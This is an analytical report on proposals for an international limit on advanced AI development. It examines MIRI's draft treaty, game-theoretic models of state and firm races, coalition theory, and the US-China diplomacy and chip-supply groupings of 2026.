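MIRI wants to stop progress in training methods and chip efficiency by restricting research into them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments could conceivably keep track of them. But under a research ban, countries without chips would matter too, because one could undermine the ban by giving a few dozen of these researchers somewhere to work and publish. The draft forbids members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere, and MIRI would discourage experts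 from travelling to uncooperative states. Many governments and scientists would find these restrictions harder to accept than inspections of data centres.

*Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights, also make the list of states longer. Anyone with suitable chips can run such a model, and no treaty can take back the copies. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have published the weights of some of their best models, so open-weight models may be only months behind the leading models. Adapting an existing model takes much less computation than training a new one, so Scher and colleagues set a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for further training. If a company published a model that was dangerous simply to run, controls on training would come too late, and the limit would have to include every state with enough chips to run it.

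A limit would also have to cover chips already sold. The draft gives members 120 days to locate their clusters and move them into monitored facilities, although Scher and colleagues expect that finding all the small ones would take about two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so members would find most of the computing power in the early weeks. Chips in non-party states would stay outside the system until they wore out or became obsolete, so fewer states would need to join as time passed, provided that nobody replaced those chips.

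### Whether any list would be enough

Some critics think a limit on advanced AI would fail because the most cautious countries would stop while the least cautious carried on. Most arms limits can survive a state building a few forbidden missiles, even though this makes its neighbours less safe. But if one project anywhere could produce a catastrophic superintelligence, a limit that covered 99% of the world's chips might only change who built it.

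MIRI accepts that a single project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. But it argues that such a project would need chips, which the members control, and that members could detect a large one and stop it with sanctions, sabotage or force. It points to Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged, and to North Korea, which suffered heavy sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Scher and colleagues themselves note, however, the sanctions did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, which makes it a poor precedent if one failure would be fatal.

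The critics' argument is strongest against a limit that must hold forever. Scher and colleagues want one that lasts until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. If training costs keep falling at the present rate, controls on chips alone would not last that long, so their plan depends heavily on the research ban, where there is much less experience to draw on. If a government wanted only a few extra years to prepare, the United States, China and the main suppliers might be able to secure that time between them, even if a few small states refused.

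Critics can also object that the two indispensable governments do not want a limit. Scher and colleagues agree that neither was worried enough in 2025 to stop. They expect this to change if leaders come to share their view of the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade a government. This may happen, but leaders who accepted a 10% risk estimate might still race if they thought a rival would otherwise build advanced AI first, or if they believed their own scientists could control it.

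Scher and colleagues consider a stricter plan, in which members would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others far more time to respond than if it already had the chips. They prefer to keep the chips running under supervision, because people could go on using existing AI systems. This also preserves the main reward for joining, since the coalition would still have chips to offer states that are deciding whether to join.

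## Formal models of AI restraint and what changes with more than two players

Whether a 10% chance of extinction would persuade a government to stop developing advanced AI depends on what it expects from winning and what it expects its rivals to do. Several recent models quantify these expectations, though most have only two players.

### A leader and a follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, so W is the advantage of winning. A catastrophe harms each state by C. Racing and starting with a lead both improve a state's chance of winning.

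If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^−B)q − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and B measures how much racing speeds a state up. If the rival races, the state should still pause when C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1. The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's settings, with W = 1 and B = 1.5.

| State's chance of winning if both choose alike | C at which it pauses if the rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if the rival races |
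|---|---|---|
| 95% | Any | Any |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 27% | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 17.8 |

Two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 1.6 and in an assurance game if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If winning matters less (W = 0.7), the assurance game begins at a C of about 0.8.

The follower is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning and C is 3, the leader pauses and the follower races. This result depends on the model's odd assumption that somebody still wins when both states pause, with the leader still the favourite, which makes the pause more like a slow, careful race than a ban. A leader would have much more to lose if asked to give up the prize altogether.

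Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure what a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, which advances at g times the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If the risk is constant whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, the equilibria depend on where that risk falls relative to two cutoffs, (1 −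 g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria. Above 1, unconditional racing is not an equilibrium.

The middle range disappears if β is zero, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint in this range is harder to sustain when firms keep new models secret for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

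### Monitoring that is strict enough and cheap enough

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two countries and asks whether monitoring can sustain a pause. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0.

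If q is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which falls to 2.5 when q reaches about 32%. Monitoring at that level can therefore deter a country even though cheating would still succeed about two times in three. Those odds may not reassure a government that fears a single success.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how often inspectors would find a violation and how long the other country has to respond. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and the other country has w months, the chance is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m can be at most about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

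In the main example, w is the time a follower six months behind would need to catch up with the paused leader. It starts at 12 months rather than six because a follower learns less from a leader that has stopped. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country catches up faster if it starts cheating later.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond, in months | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
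|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. This supports capping chip production as well as training, as MIRI's draft would allow.

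Even when monitoring is strict and affordable, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects the other to advance gets a payoff of 1.0 by advancing too. Pausing gets it 1.0 if inspectors find the other's violation in time and 0.6 if they don't. Monitoring thus leaves two equilibria, as in an assurance game, and each country still needs a reason to expect restraint from the other.

Greater danger makes restraint easier in Roussel and colleagues' model, but in Gan's model it can also make the threat of retaliation less credible. Gan's example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If the chance is 80%, as in the scenario behind the paper's calibration, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the leader's threat to restart credible again after 6.1 months, but the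 agreement then works only until month 10.4.

### How much development a limit must cover

A participation threshold for AI can also be a share of the world's frontier development. Let c be the share that is both inside the limit and verified, and suppose that membership is worth v₀ + v₁c to a developer. Complying costs the developer a, and there is a probability p that inspectors wrongly impose a penalty F. If staying outside is worth nothing, the developer joins when v₀ + v₁c − a − pF is above zero. The share at which it breaks even is

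c* = (a + pF − v₀)/v₁.

Suppose v₀ is 0, v₁ is 10, complying lowers a member's payoff by 3, and an honest member has a 5% chance of wrongly receiving a penalty of 20. Then c* is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. Doubling the penalty raises c* to 50%, because an honest member's expected loss from wrongful penalties rises from 1 to 2.

The penalty must be high enough to deter secret cheating. If a cheating state saves the 3 and gains another 4, and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 7/(0.5 − 0.05), or about 15.6. If they catch 90%, it only has to exceed about 8.2. A penalty of 10 would then be enough, and c* would fall to 35%. Better detection therefore deters cheating and also allows a lower penalty, which makes states more willing to join. A harsher penalty also deters cheating, but it discourages joining.

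Free riding raises the threshold. If an outsider enjoys benefits of 6c, membership adds only 4c, and c* rises to 100%. If the outsider's benefits exceed 6c, the developer never joins.

The formula also assumes that each percentage point of coverage is worth the same. Since most large AI data centres are in the United States, a c* of 40% would mean that American membership alone was enough to make China join, which is hard to believe. If membership were instead worth nothing until coverage reached 90%, roughly the two countries' combined share, each would be pivotal.

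### Deals between pairs of developers

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) covers any number of competing developers. The underlying race model has a range in which a developer releases its AI despite expecting to lose by it, because waiting would let a rival go first. This range exists if (1 − π)D > IS/(1 − 2S), where π is the chance of a safe release, D is the damage from an unsafe one, I is the cost of development, and S is the follower's share of the value. With I = 1, S = 0.25 and D = 10, the range disappears only when π reaches 95%.

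Kapelko's remedy is a matchmaker that helps pairs of developers share chips and data, charges them a fee, and spends it on making AI safer. Suppose sharing would raise two developers' combined value by 20, but finding and negotiating a deal themselves would cost them 25, so they would not do it. If the matchmaker charges the pair 12, each comes out 4 ahead, so they join voluntarily.

This plan could do some good without a critical mass, because even the first deal pays for some safety research. But the deal also speeds up the race, and the fee is supposed to equal the expected harm from that acceleration (a "Pigouvian" tax), so it rises with D. If the harm in the example were 30, the right fee would exceed the 20 that the developers gain, and there would be no deal. Kapelko assumes that the gains are much larger than any reasonable fee, but this seems least likely to hold when the danger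 is greatest. The research must also not make AI much more capable, since beyond a certain point more deals would make things worse.

### A third and a fourth state

None of these models describes several states deciding together whether to accept a limit. The models by Roussel, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh have two players each. Kapelko's has many, but each deal involves only two, and what they gain from it does not depend on how many others have joined. Wider membership does help stop pairs from bypassing the matchmaker to avoid the fee, because the threat of exclusion is weak when few developers take part. The coverage calculation allows for any number of developers, but it is done for one at a time, with the others' choices taken as given. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to more companies, but a company's unsafe choices put only its own earnings at risk, so there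 is no shared catastrophe to prevent.

Roussel and colleagues leave models with more than two players to future work, but they expect additional players to make a pause harder to sustain, based on an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. We can work out roughly why from the two-player models, although the extensions below are not in the papers.

A single state outside the agreement can undermine the limit. In Gan's example, a follower that keeps racing overtakes a paused leader after 12 months. If two states paused and a third in the follower's position did not, the two would presumably face the same 12-month deadline, however well they monitored each other. Adding states also makes it more likely that at least one refuses. If each independently has a 10% chance of preferring to race whatever the others do, the chance that none does is 81% with two states, 73% with three and 66%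 with four.

Monitoring costs multiply if each state insists on monitoring all the others itself. Two states need two monitoring arrangements, three need six, and four need twelve. At the start of Gan's pause, watching one rival costs 0.86, so watching two would cost about 1.72, more than the 1.5 a country gains from cooperation. A shared inspectorate could keep the cost per member at 0.86, but all three would have to trust its findings. Another reason Scher and colleagues prefer a small group is that an agreement with fewer parties can respond more quickly.

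It also matters which state leads and how far apart each pair of states is. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so at the baseline cost an agreement could never start. If the leader would have 60% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperation, and the agreement ends in month 2.9. With three states, a limit might last only as long as it could between the most difficult pair. If the leader itself stays outside, the others can gain little time by pausing.

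There is little experimental evidence on this point. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that when language models played a game of war and peace, adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. This result fits the argument, but the behavior of language models is weak evidence of how governments would act.

### Whether the contest is a stag hunt at all

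Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt. One country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, so they see no prize that only one side can win. Cooperation could bring both countries more trade and help them avoid dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the threat each poses to the other.

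This is a better argument for trade and communication than for a limit on development, because many people can use the same model but two states cannot both be militarily dominant. Babic and Wong also do not compare what a country gets by cooperating with what it gets by breaking away, and that comparison determines whether a game is a stag hunt.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Advancing by one unit makes a country one unit more secure whatever its rival does, so a country never gains by pausing alone. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that would hit both countries, so the conclusion largely follows from what the model leaves out.

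Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a test that allows for both views. They study agreements between two blocs that rely on AI chips with built-in devices to prove how they are used. Continued cooperation is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A bloc has no reason to break the agreement if

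U × (1 − P) × Q < 1,

where U is the value of winning safely, P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and Q is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins.

| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (P) | First to break away wins (Q) | Value of breaking away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 60% | 0.81 | Restraint |
| 1.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.08 | Race |
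| 1.5 | 35% | 80% | 0.78 | Restraint |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 1.62 | Race |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 0.81 | Restraint |

Two governments could therefore agree that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still disagree about whether to join a limit, because one expects a decisive lead and the other does not. If P is above 1 − 1/U, restraint is better even for a bloc that is certain to win. For a U of 1.5, this cutoff is one in three. The paper gives the cutoff as 1/U, which does not follow from its own inequality.

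The test treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, which makes restraint look somewhat too attractive. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If so, losing the race is less bad than the test assumes, and states will be more tempted to break away.

Adding states need not change whether cooperating is better than breaking away. Suppose that n equal states value control in proportion to how much of it they have, so that cooperation is worth 1 to each state and winning is worth n. If the others noticed a violation at once, the violator's chance of winning would be 1/n, and breaking away would be worth 1 − P for any n. But if a head start raised that chance to 1.5/n, breaking away would be worth 1.5(1 − P), which is more than cooperation unless P is at least a third. On these assumptions, quick detection matters more than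 the number of states.

The models can show what a government would have to believe to prefer restraint, but nobody has measured whether any government believes it, and none of the payoffs are estimated from how states have behaved. Gan calls the national values illustrative, Aarne and Petrie choose values that seem reasonable, and Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of researchers.

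Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. In the second row of the table, breaking away is worth 1.08 to a state with an 80% chance of winning, so concessions that raised the value of cooperation from 1 to 1.1 would be enough to persuade it to join.

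## Rival groups of states and whether they add up to enough

In the models above, each state decides for itself. But states also form groups, and if each group decides as a unit, a contest among many states can become one between two groups.

### Two blocs instead of many states

Schelling imagines all the players divided into two coalitions of equal size, each able to decide for its members or make them comply. Players who would face a prisoner's dilemma separately may not face one as two coalitions, because a coalition considers how each member's restraint benefits the other members, while a state acting alone ignores that benefit to others.

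Each bloc has to judge whether its members are better off restraining themselves than arming too if the other bloc arms, and whether they are better off restraining themselves than free riding if the other bloc shows restraint. The answers produce four possible games.

The table shows one example of each, for six states in two blocs of three. The payoffs are invented, and x is again the number of other states that restrain themselves. In every row, a state deciding alone would do best by arming, no matter what the others did. Every state gets 0 if both blocs arm.

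| Payoff from arming | Payoff from restraint | Both blocs restrain themselves | One bloc restrains itself alone | One bloc arms alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3x − 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 6 | Restraint is dominant |
| 2x | 3x − 8 | 7 | −2 | 6 | Assurance game |
| 3x | 2x − 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 | Each bloc prefers the opposite of the other's choice |
| 2x | 3x − 10 | 5 | −4 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |

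When each bloc prefers the opposite of the other's choice, one restrains itself and the other free rides. With straight-line payoffs like these, such preferences can arise only if each additional restrained state helps the armed more than the restrained, as it might if states arm for superiority. Schelling adds that a bloc may then restrain only some of its members. In his example, each bloc restrains half of its members and gets an average of 2.5, although everyone would get 3 if all restrained themselves. A bloc that can predict the other's reaction restrains even fewer members, to make the other restrain more, and the total falls further.

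Blocs of unequal size can produce nine different games. Suppose one state in the assurance game changes sides, leaving blocs of four and two. The four now get 1 each even if only they restrain themselves, so they show restraint whatever the other two choose. The two get 8 by arming and would get 7 by joining the restraint, so they arm.

This is how a restrained coalition becomes "too large" in Schelling's sense, so that the remaining states have no reason to form their own. The four states could threaten to arm again unless the other two cooperated, but carrying out the threat would leave the four worse off. Recruiting a member from the rival bloc can therefore prevent a limit that two equal blocs might have reached.

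### Three groups and what they limit

Three groups of states formed around AI between December 2025 and September 2026. None of them resembles Schelling's disciplined coalitions very closely.

| Group | Who is in | Who is out | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | The United States, 23 other countries, the European Union and Taiwan | China, Canada, Mexico | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 28 other countries | The United States | None announced |
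| September 2026 call for control of frontier AI | 22 countries and the European Commission | The United States, China | A declaration of principle |

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supplies needed to build AI, from minerals to data centres. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against unfair trade and protect sensitive technologies, but not to limit AI. The table gives the membership in June 2026 from Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which also notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as members, so with Taiwan the group includes all the main supplier states.

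Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The American broadcaster VOA (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The State Department's announcement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and security, but none on limiting what members build.

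The ten signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed ten.

The members do not yet act as a bloc. The day after the declaration, the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that the new rules require licences for shipments to five countries but exempt companies based in the United States. One of the five is Singapore, which had just signed the declaration. The US government apparently did not think the declaration was enough to keep Chinese firms from using the chips.

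The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, began with an agreement signed on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China describes the organization's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance. Members other than China might matter as markets or data centre sites, but a limit on the leading models would depend almost entirely on China.

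In September, during the opening week of the United Nations General Assembly, Finland and Norway, which also belong to Pax Silica, led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical measures, including licences for AI companies and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. The same week, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

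Together, Pax Silica and the Shanghai organization include the indispensable developer states and all the main suppliers. Those members would probably be enough for a limit, but neither group has adopted one, so their combined membership is little evidence of how close the world is to having one.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how capable a model either country could build.

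The understanding is also hard to rely on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump said the two had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, and he told Fox News that both wanted moderate safety rules. But he also told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A Chinese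 official could therefore quote Trump as either open or opposed to international AI rules.

The two countries have also been trying to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York in September, in talks that left out chip export controls, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that week, the leaders agreed to a wider dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

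In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and the two governments relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after a warning. The article cited Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

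A working channel would be a useful intermediate step, because each government could see whether the other reported its own failures honestly. They would learn much less from it about hidden training runs, which a government breaking a limit would have strong reason not to report.

### Two blocs that restrain themselves and then agree

One way to reach a common limit would be for each bloc to adopt its own limit before the two negotiate. They would then need only one bargain between them, and each bloc's leader could inspect and supply its own partners. In Schelling's most favourable game, blocs would restrain themselves without any bargain, even though none of their members would do so separately.

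The main objection is that neither bloc has much reason to go first. If the American bloc stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, by the estimate behind the MIRI draft. At best, the two blocs are in an assurance game, where restraint benefits each bloc only if both choose it. They would have to agree before restraining themselves, or do both at the same time.

The other states in each bloc may also add little to what its leader contributes. If nearly all of the leading models in one bloc are American and nearly all of those in the other are Chinese, restraint by the partners hardly reduces the threat each bloc poses to the other. The United States and China would decide whether to stop, though their partners could still help by policing chip sales and refusing to host secret projects.

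### A limit that begins with the United States and China

The United States and China could instead agree directly and invite others to join. This route needs the fewest governments, and the two have about 90% of the computing power in the survey cited earlier. Once both had stopped, each would want to keep chips away from anyone who might overtake them. That would answer Schelling's "too large" problem, because outsiders without chips could not easily free ride by building advanced models. The two leaders also meet often. Shenzhen was their third meeting of 2026, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

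However, neither government has shown that it wants such a limit. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models. As long as both governments believe this, more meetings may produce rules about accidents and military use without slowing development.

Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research quoted by CNA, thinks AI safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing no longer knows whom to talk to in Washington. She adds that Trump is less able to keep his promises since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

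These obstacles could change faster than the supply chain. If both governments came to fear advanced AI more than each other, this would be the shortest of the three routes. Other countries might resent terms they had not set, but most could do little to stop two great powers that had accepted limits themselves.

### Middle powers and the supply chain

A third possibility is that the lead comes from middle powers, states that do not build the most capable models but have something the leaders need. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could stop supplying chips and equipment unless both the United States and China accept a limit. They would not have to wait for either to move first. The September call shows that concern about control of AI extends well beyond those two countries.

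Middle powers could also use their markets to influence AI companies. Aguirre proposes that every country exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A large market such as the European Union might do this without restricting the chip trade. But a company banned from selling there could still train models, and it may decide that other customers, including its own government, are worth more.

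Cutting off chips would put more pressure on developers, but China already does without many of the best chips, so the suppliers have less left to withhold from it than from the United States. An equal cut-off would mostly slow American companies and could help Chinese ones catch up. The United States would probably treat the cut-off as a hostile act, and several of the suppliers depend on it for protection.

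China could retaliate as well. Chim Lee, an analyst quoted by CNA, expects Beijing to see a bill in Congress that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China as "a pretty big red line". Suppliers that threatened both countries would lose their best customers and risk punishment from both, which makes the threat hard to believe.

Middle powers could more plausibly support an agreement between the United States and China. They could offer inspectors whom both sides might accept, or draft the definition of a serious incident that the alert channel still lacks. They could also promise in advance not to sell chips to countries outside the agreement once the United States and China had joined. That promise would be much easier to keep, because neither Washington nor Beijing would then want to punish them for it.

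### A club built to win the race

Pax Silica's founders designed it for competition. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, said "we will win the AI race" and named secure supply chains as one of three fronts. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as competing with China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

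If a club like Pax Silica made American leaders more confident of winning a race, they would have less reason to accept a limit, as Aarne and Petrie's test implies.

It could also weaken the threat to withhold chips, by encouraging China to make its own. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American curbs to have this effect. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of the H200 chips the United States allows them to buy, as they try to develop their own, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. Members also already receive access to technology without restraining themselves, so they may see little reason to accept a limit to keep it.

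The same club could also make a limit easier to enforce, because it gives customs and security officials from supplier states practice working together. Bean thinks the real-time tracking planned under a pilot project in Panama could help enforce export controls on AI chips. An inspectorate would need much the same information to know where the chips had gone.

By the logic of Gan's model, holding back China's computing power would give the United States more time to respond to cheating but could leave China with less to gain from a pause.

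Much may depend on whether China could regain access to chips by accepting a limit. The United States has not made that offer so far. Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best available. That timetable depends on how fast American technology advances, and Chinese restraint would not shorten it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state outside the treaty could escape some trade restrictions by showing that it complied. Pax Silica could make a similar offer on chips, but its members would first have to accept a limit themselves.
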